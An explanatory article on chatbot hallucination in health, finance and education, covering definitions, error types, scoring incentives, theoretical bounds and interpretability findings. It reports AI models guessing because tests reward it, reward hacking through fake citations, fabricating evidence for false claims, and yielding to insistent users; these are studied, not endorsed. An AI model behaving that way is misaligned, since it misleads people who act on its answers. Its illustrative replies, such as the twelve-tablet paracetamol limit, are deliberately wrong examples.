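# Hallucination in chatbots used for health, finance and education, and why simple fixes fall short

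## What counts as a hallucination in a chatbot conversation

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a chatbot that is false or that is not supported by the chatbot's sources or the conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed questions using a large language model, a statistical system trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. Their answers are nearly always fluent, and many are right. Hallucinations matter most when people act on what they read, for instance by taking a medicine, moving savings or learning a method.

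Three invented exchanges, one each from health, finance and education, illustrate what can go wrong.

An adult with a headache asks how much paracetamol is safe. The chatbot replies that the dose is one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, with no more than twelve tablets in 24 hours. The number twelve is wrong, since the usual adult limit is eight tablets, or 4 grams. The rest of the sentence is correct, and twelve looks consistent with it because two tablets every four hours come to twelve a day. The reply also omits that many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol and count towards the limit.

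A saver with £80,000 in a British pension asks her provider's chatbot how much she can withdraw tax-free. The chatbot finds the provider's guidance, which states that she can usually take up to a quarter of the pot tax-free and that the rest counts as taxable income. It then tells her she can take a quarter tax-free each year. The phrase "each year" is wrong and has no basis in the guidance. If she took her £20,000 now and withdrew more next year, the new withdrawal would be taxable.

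A false premise is a mistaken assumption in the user's question that the model builds on. For example, a pupil writes that (x + 3)² is the same as x² + 9 and asks for a hint on solving (x + 3)² = 25. The chatbot suggests subtracting 9 from both sides, which gives x² = 16, so that x is 4 or −4. The subtraction is valid, but the chatbot has accepted the pupil's incorrect expansion. (x + 3)² is x² + 6x + 9, and the correct solutions are 2 and −8.

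### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it. In the paracetamol reply, "eight" and "twelve" would both have had some probability at the point where the number appears, and nothing in the basic procedure looks up the limit. Because of the randomness, the same question can also get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time.

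The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that came next more likely. What the model learns about medicines or tax law is stored in those parameters and goes no further than the date of the newest text in the collection. Further training turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions. People write or rate sample replies, and developers adjust the model towards the replies that raters prefer. Raters may prefer a reply because it is true, but also because it is clear, friendly or confident in tone. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) divide development into six stages (data collection, architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and the production of answers) and find contributing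 causes of hallucination at each.

The model's input usually includes more than the latest question. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test set of Korean financial dialogues, represents the reply at turn n as aₙ = f(Hₙ, qₙ, Pₙ), where Hₙ is the conversation so far, qₙ is the current question and Pₙ is any passages retrieved by a search. Hₙ includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, whether right or wrong.

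Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills P. The software first fetches relevant passages, and the model then answers from them. The aim is grounding, which means tying an answer to identifiable sources that support it. Verification is a check on a drafted answer by a model, a tool or a person, before or after the user sees it. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that abstaining prevents a false statement but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can add some.

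### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A factual error is a false statement, regardless of what the model was given to read. A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts or goes beyond the documents or conversation the model was given. The tablet limit is a factual error. The pension reply is both, because "each year" departs from the guidance and misstates the tax rule.

A chatbot's answer can be true and still contradict the text it was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might not, because it is true.

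The history of the word explains the split. According to Liu and colleagues, it entered language research through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Their work produced two terms that are still widely used. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source can neither confirm nor refute. Alansari and Luqman illustrate both with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is intrinsic because it contradicts the reference text. An answer that names the right author but adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797" is extrinsic, because the reference text doesn't give that date, though it may well be correct. "Hallucination" came to mean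 a plain falsehood about the world only after chatbots began answering from their parameters, without a source document.

Bang and colleagues keep the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination but define the extrinsic kind as output inconsistent with the model's training data, which they treat separately from factual error. Suppose a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked after the 2024 Paris games which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is wrong, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches the training text. Now suppose a user supplies a document that says the 2024 games were on Mars, asks what the document says, and gets the answer "Paris". They count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games were in Paris. This scheme makes sense for a developer who wants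 to know which part of a system failed, but it is less useful to a patient, who suffers the same harm from an outdated dose whether or not it was once in a textbook.

Liu and colleagues propose that each study state its assumptions by specifying a reference (what counts as true), a view (how much of the reference the model had access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). A reply then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those assumptions. Claims that the reference cannot settle are labelled "unknown", not hallucinations. This rule differs from others in use, such as that of Cho and colleagues, who count unsupported additions as hallucinations.

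### The kinds of error that matter in use

Eight forms of error recur across the literature. Some are much easier to notice than others, so knowing which form an error takes helps people decide what to do with an answer.

A chatbot may invent a fact. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model is asked about a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist and describes its unique collections. A chatbot may also get a number wrong in an otherwise correct statement. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) mentions a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, and *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood pressure target that shifts from 130/80 to 135/85. Altering a qualifier, such as "each year", changes the scope of a true statement. In another example from *When Rubrics Fail*, a study shows that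 a drug can help people with severe, treatment-resistant depression, but the reply calls it an effective treatment for depression.

Citations go wrong through reference failures, where the cited source does not exist or the reply misidentifies it, and content failures, where the source exists but does not support the claim attached to it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a content failure in which a model cites the paper behind SimpleQA, a real set of test questions, for the claim that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The model identifies the paper correctly, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who clicked the link and saw the right title would be wrongly reassured.

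In faulty reasoning, the chatbot draws an invalid conclusion from accurate information. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing medical and other high-risk content, has a category for invalid clinical inferences from evidence that the model identified correctly. When a chatbot contradicts an earlier turn, a reader who remembers that turn can detect the error without an outside source.

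A chatbot may accept a false premise that the user supplies. *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of real patient questions, defines a presupposition as something the patient "assumes to be true" in asking. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions at five strengths, from a neutral inquiry to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. They tested reasoning models available in December 2025. These models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, left 26–42% of the false claims unchallenged and agreed more often as the user's wording grew more insistent. In 240 failures that the team read closely, the models often made small errors while assembling supporting evidence, then built on them in later steps. In about 12% of these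 failures, the models made up evidence outright, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing in support of the claim.

The last type is omission, which means leaving out something the user needed to know. For example, advice on the antidepressant sertraline may contain no false statements but fail to warn against stopping abruptly. An omission is not strictly a hallucination, since nothing false is stated, but it belongs on the list because it can do the same damage.

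Pan and colleagues built one of several medical schemes, with seven categories, for red-teaming, which means probing a system to expose its failures. They assigned an automated checker to each category. The table compares their categories with the kinds just described.

| Medical category | What its checker looks for | Corresponding kinds |
|---|---|---|
| False or outdated medical facts | Inaccurate medical statements | Invented fact, wrong number, altered qualifier |
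| Incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations | Fabricated, wrong, irrelevant or ambiguous citations | Invented or misused citation |
| Faulty reasoning chains | Inconsistency and invalid inference | Faulty reasoning |
| Neglect, distortion or fabrication of provided context | Details from the user's prompt that the reply drops, changes or makes up | Contradiction of an earlier turn, altered qualifier, wrong number |
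| Harmful or unsafe recommendations | Unsafe advice, incorrect dosages | Wrong number; omission, where it makes the advice unsafe |
| Failure to follow instructions | Departures from what the user asked for | None |
| Other inaccuracies | Anything left over, such as conflating gender and biological sex | No fixed counterpart |

The fit is loose because most of the seven categories describe how a reply went wrong, while "harmful or unsafe" describes what could follow from it. The twelve-tablet limit would fall under both false facts and unsafe recommendations. Omission and false premise have no category. The omissions that the context checker flags are details the user supplied and the reply ignored, not warnings the chatbot failed to volunteer. A false premise would presumably count as a false fact if the reply repeated it, or as unsafe advice if the reply acted on it.

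### Why published rates are hard to compare

Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of grounding in either the supplied documents or the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. They exclude retrieval errors (the search fetched irrelevant documents), stale or skewed training data, and reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3. Pan and colleagues explicitly include outdated facts and faulty reasoning. They would also count a false statement that came from the wrong passage, because their fact checker checks the statement, not its origin. A reply that faithfully repeats a withdrawn guideline could therefore be a hallucination under Pan and colleagues' definition but not under Fan and colleagues'.

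Other medical work uses the term even more broadly. Farrow and colleagues define hallucinations as responses that appear convincing but are factually incorrect. Their list of thirteen types, which a panel of clinicians helped revise, does not quite match that definition, since it includes omission, failure to ask for needed information, and sending someone with a tension headache to the emergency department. The broader list is still defensible. The team planted such errors in chatbot answers, and twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In about 80% of the reviews, they concluded that the error would change diagnosis or management. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* also includes critical omissions and misunderstanding of the task among its eight categories.

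Studies also differ in the unit they count. Fan and colleagues split most replies into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately, and divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of verifiable ones. Pan and colleagues record one verdict for each reply. Both methods can be applied correctly to the same chatbot and give very different rates. If ten replies each contain twenty verifiable claims, one of them hallucinated, the claim-based rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%, and the reply-based rate is 100%.

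Researchers also dispute whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. Under this strict definition, a model that answers "I'm not sure, but perhaps twelve tablets" has not hallucinated, though many tests would mark it wrong. The distinction seems worth keeping in health or finance, where a hedge at least gives the reader a reason to check the answer.

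Kim and colleagues then classify confident errors by rewording the question, about ten times by default. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the puzzle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People say "two" although they know it was Noah. If no version produces the right answer or an admission of doubt, they call the error a confabulation. They acknowledge that the label depends on how many versions the tester tries. It therefore describes a test result more than a fixed property of the model.

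In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. A language model perceives nothing, so some researchers think "confabulation" is a closer term. It is the clinical word for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Others prefer "fabrication", and some philosophers argue for "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk produced without regard to whether it is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen databases that found no consistent usage. "Hallucination" remains the common term. The choice of word matters less than whether a study defines what it counted.

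### What a conversation adds to a single question

Unlike exam questions, real questions seldom contain everything the answer depends on. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 exchanges between patients and verified medical professionals on an online forum. They observe that patients may reveal critical details only gradually and ask questions that contain false assumptions.

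Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of missing context by cutting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one new piece per turn. For example, a maths problem about a boy making snowballs began with the question of how long he would need, and later turns gave his hourly output, his target and the rate at which the snowballs melt. Across fifteen models, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. The models tended to assume the missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it. Such an assumption can become a faithfulness error, because the user never said it.

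Those models are now old, but newer medical work has found a similar pattern. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into consultations in which fifteen models had to question a simulated patient. Their accuracy was much lower than when they read the full record, and it levelled off after roughly six to twelve turns. Resident physicians in matched simulations were nearly twice as accurate in fewer turns, so the models' low accuracy was not simply due to patients withholding information. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers one explanation: models often take a user's fragmentary follow-up as confirming an earlier assumption when the user meant to correct it.

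Errors also carry forward. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) describe a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that registers the opposite. The assistant then searches only flights that leave before six, so further details about price or airline cannot lead it to the right one. When the traveller rejects a suggestion, that shows something is wrong but not which earlier step caused it. The researchers also note that an early misreading in a medical conversation can steer later questions towards the wrong diagnosis.

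Munnangi and Savage fed the patients' questions to five models in order, with each model's own replies as context, and found that a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely when the previous answer was wrong. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test on hospital discharge summaries, found a smaller gap, with accuracy averaging 83% after a correct turn and 75% after a wrong one. Neither result proves by itself that one error caused the next, since a model may answer both questions wrong because the case is difficult. Users' suggestions can also lead to errors. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen models on clinical questions and found that models that had first abstained switched to a suggested answer at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

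These errors would be less serious if users could spot them. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, treats plausibility as the defining feature of a hallucination and notes that it depends on the reader. It cites a 2013 survey in which doctors disagreed with about a third of the diagnoses that patients had reached with online information, although the patients had found them convincing. Expertise helps, but checking is still slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check just over 120 claims from ten replies on research topics, which took about ten hours, much of it spent understanding the cited papers. The saver with the pension question has neither the training nor the time for this, and she would need to know the rule she was asking about to notice that "each year" is wrong.

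## Mathematical arguments for why models guess

Some false answers follow from the way developers train and test language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training produces a model that sometimes states falsehoods even if every training text is true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which keeps both claims and adds an experiment.

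### Generating answers and judging them

The claim about pre-training concerns the base model, which is the model before any further training. Every plausible text belongs either to a set V of valid texts or to a set E of errors, which each contain at least one falsehood. A text x has probability p(x) in the source of the training data, which is assumed to contain no errors, and probability p̂(x) under the base model. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, or the chance that a text it generates contains a falsehood.

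Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a yes-or-no task that they call Is-It-Valid. Each test item has an even chance of being a valid text, picked according to p, or an error, picked at random from E. The task is to tell which. A language model can do this without extra training: accept a text if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. The share of items it misjudges is err_iiv. The theorem is:

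err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for a fact such as a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, equals |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts the model accepts. It is the gap between how often the model generates those texts and how often they occur in the source.

The proof treats the two ways of misjudging a text separately. If the model accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model rejects valid texts, the total probability it gives to all rejected texts must be within δ of those valid texts' share of the source. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must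 go to errors.

For example, suppose the only plausible texts are 365 statements giving one person's birthday, and the model has no information about the date, so it gives each statement a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

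The theorem is informative only when δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. Developers adjust the model to minimise cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts. Suppose the model generates the texts in T too often. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the cross-entropy, and the slope of that reduction is exactly δ. If training has settled at a minimum and the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, δ must therefore be close to zero. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns how often the model generates certain texts and does not show whether a user can rely on an answer given with 80% confidence.

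### Facts that appear only once

The theorem applies most strongly to facts that follow no pattern. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the other 999 did not give that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess whether a date is correct for those people, so err_iiv is at least about 10%. The theorem doubles this, which gives an error rate of at least about 20%.

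The 200 facts that appear once indicate how much is missing from the training text. A model could memorise all 200 and still invent dates for people the text doesn't mention. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the text doesn't solve the problem either, because a base model that imitates its training text will abstain at about the rate found in that text and make up a date the rest of the time.

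In the full version, the guaranteed minimum error rate is the singleton rate minus δ and two corrections. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The corrections are 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the minimum before subtracting δ is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and picks the others at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

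Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for a model that generates statements without being asked a question and cannot abstain. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Such a sentence is likely to appear in text, is almost always false if made up, and cannot be checked by rule. The 2025 theorem adds questions and abstention, and includes facts without a pattern as one of several causes of error.

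Some of the other causes are needed to explain well-known failures. Capitals of countries appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory would suggest. But books and articles also appear many times, in catalogues, reference lists and authors' own web pages, and chatbots are still known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give a similar explanation for miscounted letters. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 put the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" at 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

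Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 experimental study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the theorized relationship between hallucination, facts that appear once, and calibration.

### Why tests reward a guess

After pre-training, developers train the model further, which removes many errors, including common misconceptions. They also choose between versions of a model by comparing test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing is a better strategy than abstaining, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of earning a point.

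Suppose a chatbot has an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, giving the answer earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Now suppose the examiner deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the examiner wants the chatbot to have before it answers. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. (The 2025 version has a misprint that gives it as 2.) Answering then earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and abstaining still earns 0, so the chatbot should abstain. In general, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

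| Confidence wanted (t) | Deduction for a wrong answer | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing factual errors.

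Comparing models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one point, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5, both worse than the zero a program would score by always abstaining.

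Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the questions of mainstream benchmarks, because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests. In their experiment with four leading models, withholding inconsistent answers lowered ordinary accuracy but raised scores when the questions stated the rule. Stating the rule without withholding inconsistent answers was not enough, because all four models still made so many errors that they scored below zero when the deduction for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely specify how confident they want a chatbot to be.

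The argument shows that tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in present chatbots is due to tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes without separating them experimentally. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, a comparison in which the model's ability to retrieve a fact stays nearly constant while the honest reply changes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits and flawed data produce some errors however answers are graded, and that grading increases their number. This view seems more plausible than blaming the tests alone, because the singleton argument does not depend on tests.

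### Breadth, validity and the claim of inevitability

Other theorists have studied how wide a range of valid text a model can produce without making errors. In a framework that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an algorithm receives examples one at a time from an unknown language, meaning a set of valid strings. It never receives invalid strings or feedback on its output. It has to produce new strings, and it succeeds if it makes no errors after some finite time. This is possible whenever the candidate languages can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. The result is surprising because, as Gold showed in 1967, the algorithm cannot in general identify the language.

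Avoiding errors can reduce breadth, the share of the language that the algorithm produces. Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8 and 20. The language might be the multiples of 4 or all the even numbers. An algorithm that offers only multiples of 4 makes no errors in either case, but it misses half the language if the language is the even numbers. An algorithm that also offers 6 may cover more, but 6 is an error if the language is the multiples of 4. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas also analysed this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues summarise the two sets of results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives one half as the best breadth achievable for every such list of languages. It also studies collections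 too large to list and finds that, for some of them, generation is possible only if the algorithm may keep making errors at a certain rate.

These results describe a choice that chatbot developers face between avoiding invented answers and covering more questions. A health chatbot that only repeats approved leaflets will seldom invent anything, but it will have no answer for a patient whose combination of conditions the leaflets don't cover. The results are about endless sequences, so they don't give an error rate for a chatbot.

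Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli went further in 2024 and argued that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, they define hallucination as a mismatch between a computable model and a computable function that supplies the true answers, and they prove that no model can avoid it on all inputs. Such proofs usually use diagonalisation, which lists all the models and defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the second model's answer on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. This truth is highly artificial, however, and the proof does not show how often a model errs or whether it errs on anything a person would ask. Taken literally, the definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the function has an answer.

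### Which systems escape the theorems

A program can avoid stating falsehoods by always replying "I don't know", or by looking up answers in a table of correct ones and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator. Neither program contradicts the Is-It-Valid theorem. If the training source seldom abstains, a program that always abstains has a δ close to 1, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to zero. The theorem therefore limits models that closely imitate a broad range of text, not every possible system.

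Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They expect further training to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration, and they point to OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, where further training made the well-calibrated GPT-4 base model less calibrated. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's public summary, also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer.

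Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, however, as *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows. The paper defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Suppose there are at most K true statements, a far larger number |U| of unseen statements, and no way to distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, so nearly all the probability that the model gives to unseen statements is likely to fall on false ones, however the model distributes it. More training data alone cannot eliminate these errors as long as the model continues to innovate. The lookup program avoids them because it gives no probability to unseen statements.

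The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones if the model did not see them in training. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for problems a model can solve by applying a rule, such as multiplying two large numbers or expanding (x + 3)².

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the explanation that models guess because grading rewards it. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current chatbots, must always continue the text and represents only associations between words, so it has no basis for abstaining when it should. They conclude that only an outside check can prevent hallucination. They report that their own check, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails, prevented every false answer in their experiments.

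Such a check is close to the lookup program, and its success is unsurprising where the store contains the answer. That success does not show that the model lacks usable information about its own reliability, and the SimpleQA results suggest that it has some. By default, GPT-5-mini answered about 37% of the questions and got roughly 43% of those right. When the instructions set no penalty for errors and asked for a best guess, it answered almost all of them, but its overall accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. The questions it had declined to answer were therefore mostly ones it would have got wrong. Further training can also make "I don't know" more likely, since it is a continuation like any other.

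### Medicines, tax rules and school work

Local school content comes closest to the birthday example. The date of one school's mock exam, or the novel its Year 9 classes are reading, may appear on a single web page or on none, and a model cannot derive it from a rule. Any specific answer from a model without access to that page is likely to be wrong. Algebra is at the other extreme because it follows rules. A lack of repeated examples therefore does not explain a model's algebra errors, and the bad hint about (x + 3)² must have another cause, such as the pupil's false premise.

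Rare drug interactions fall somewhere between the two. A single case report may be the only text about a particular pair of drugs, but pharmacology supplies partial patterns. For instance, an interaction is more likely if the same liver enzyme breaks down both drugs, and a model that has learned this can do better than chance. The theoretical minimum error rate also depends on the form of the question. "Do these two drugs interact?" has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the main theorem guarantees no minimum. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain. With two choices, the error rate is at least the lowest misjudgement rate that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve. An open-ended question, such as how far to reduce a dose, has many plausible wrong answers, so the main theorem applies again.

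The singleton argument assumes that questions and training text come from the same unchanging source, which is not true of recent tax rules. If a tax threshold changed after the training text was collected, the new figure appears nowhere in it, while the old one may appear thousands of times. Counting singletons would then make the topic look safe, yet the model would probably state the old figure with confidence. Kalai and colleagues list such mismatches between training and use as a separate cause of error. Searching for the current rule can help, but if the search finds nothing conclusive, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess.

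None of these arguments predicts how often a deployed product will be wrong. An outsider would need to know the training text's singleton rate for the relevant kind of fact and assume that users ask about those facts in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The bound also applies to a base model trained on error-free data. Falsehoods in real data can raise the error rate, while further training, search and filters can bring it below the bound. The daily limit for paracetamol appears in many leaflets, so the singleton argument gives no reason to expect a wrong answer such as "twelve tablets", but it does not rule it out. To find its chatbot's error rate, a clinic or pension provider has to test the chatbot on the questions its own users ask.

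## What researchers see inside models that invent answers

If a model has usable information about its own reliability, as the SimpleQA results suggest, some trace of it should exist inside the network. Researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether an answer will be wrong. They also "steer" the model by boosting, weakening or removing some activations while it runs, to test whether those activations affect the answer or only accompany it.

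### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two small Gemma 2 models from Google about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, such as the film title "12 Angry Men", and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the made-up "20 Angry Men".

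Boosting the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, which has about 2 billion parameters, made it refuse almost every question about unknown names and also a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature made it invent details about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the base model but affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that further training builds on a distinction already produced by pre-training.

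Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that helped predict errors when the model did answer, with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, describes a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When the researchers boosted the familiar-name features in the Batkin question, the model named a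 seemingly random sport.

A familiar name can also stop the model from refusing when it does not know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Invented references may therefore arise partly because recognising an author can switch off the refusal, and not only because titles are stored unreliably. Lindsey and colleagues caution that they found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be very strong, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

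### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose between answering and abstaining. The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral and Phi-4 families. Half the questions were unanswerable and came from three collections: open questions with no established answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing.

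Their measure uses the model's scores for possible first tokens, called logits, before it writes anything. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is:

Δ(x) = highest logit of a token that starts an answer − highest logit of a token that starts an abstention

The abstaining group contains 17 tokens, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as starting an answer. A margin of zero or more means that the top answering token is at least as probable as the top abstaining one. At a margin of 2, it is about seven times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

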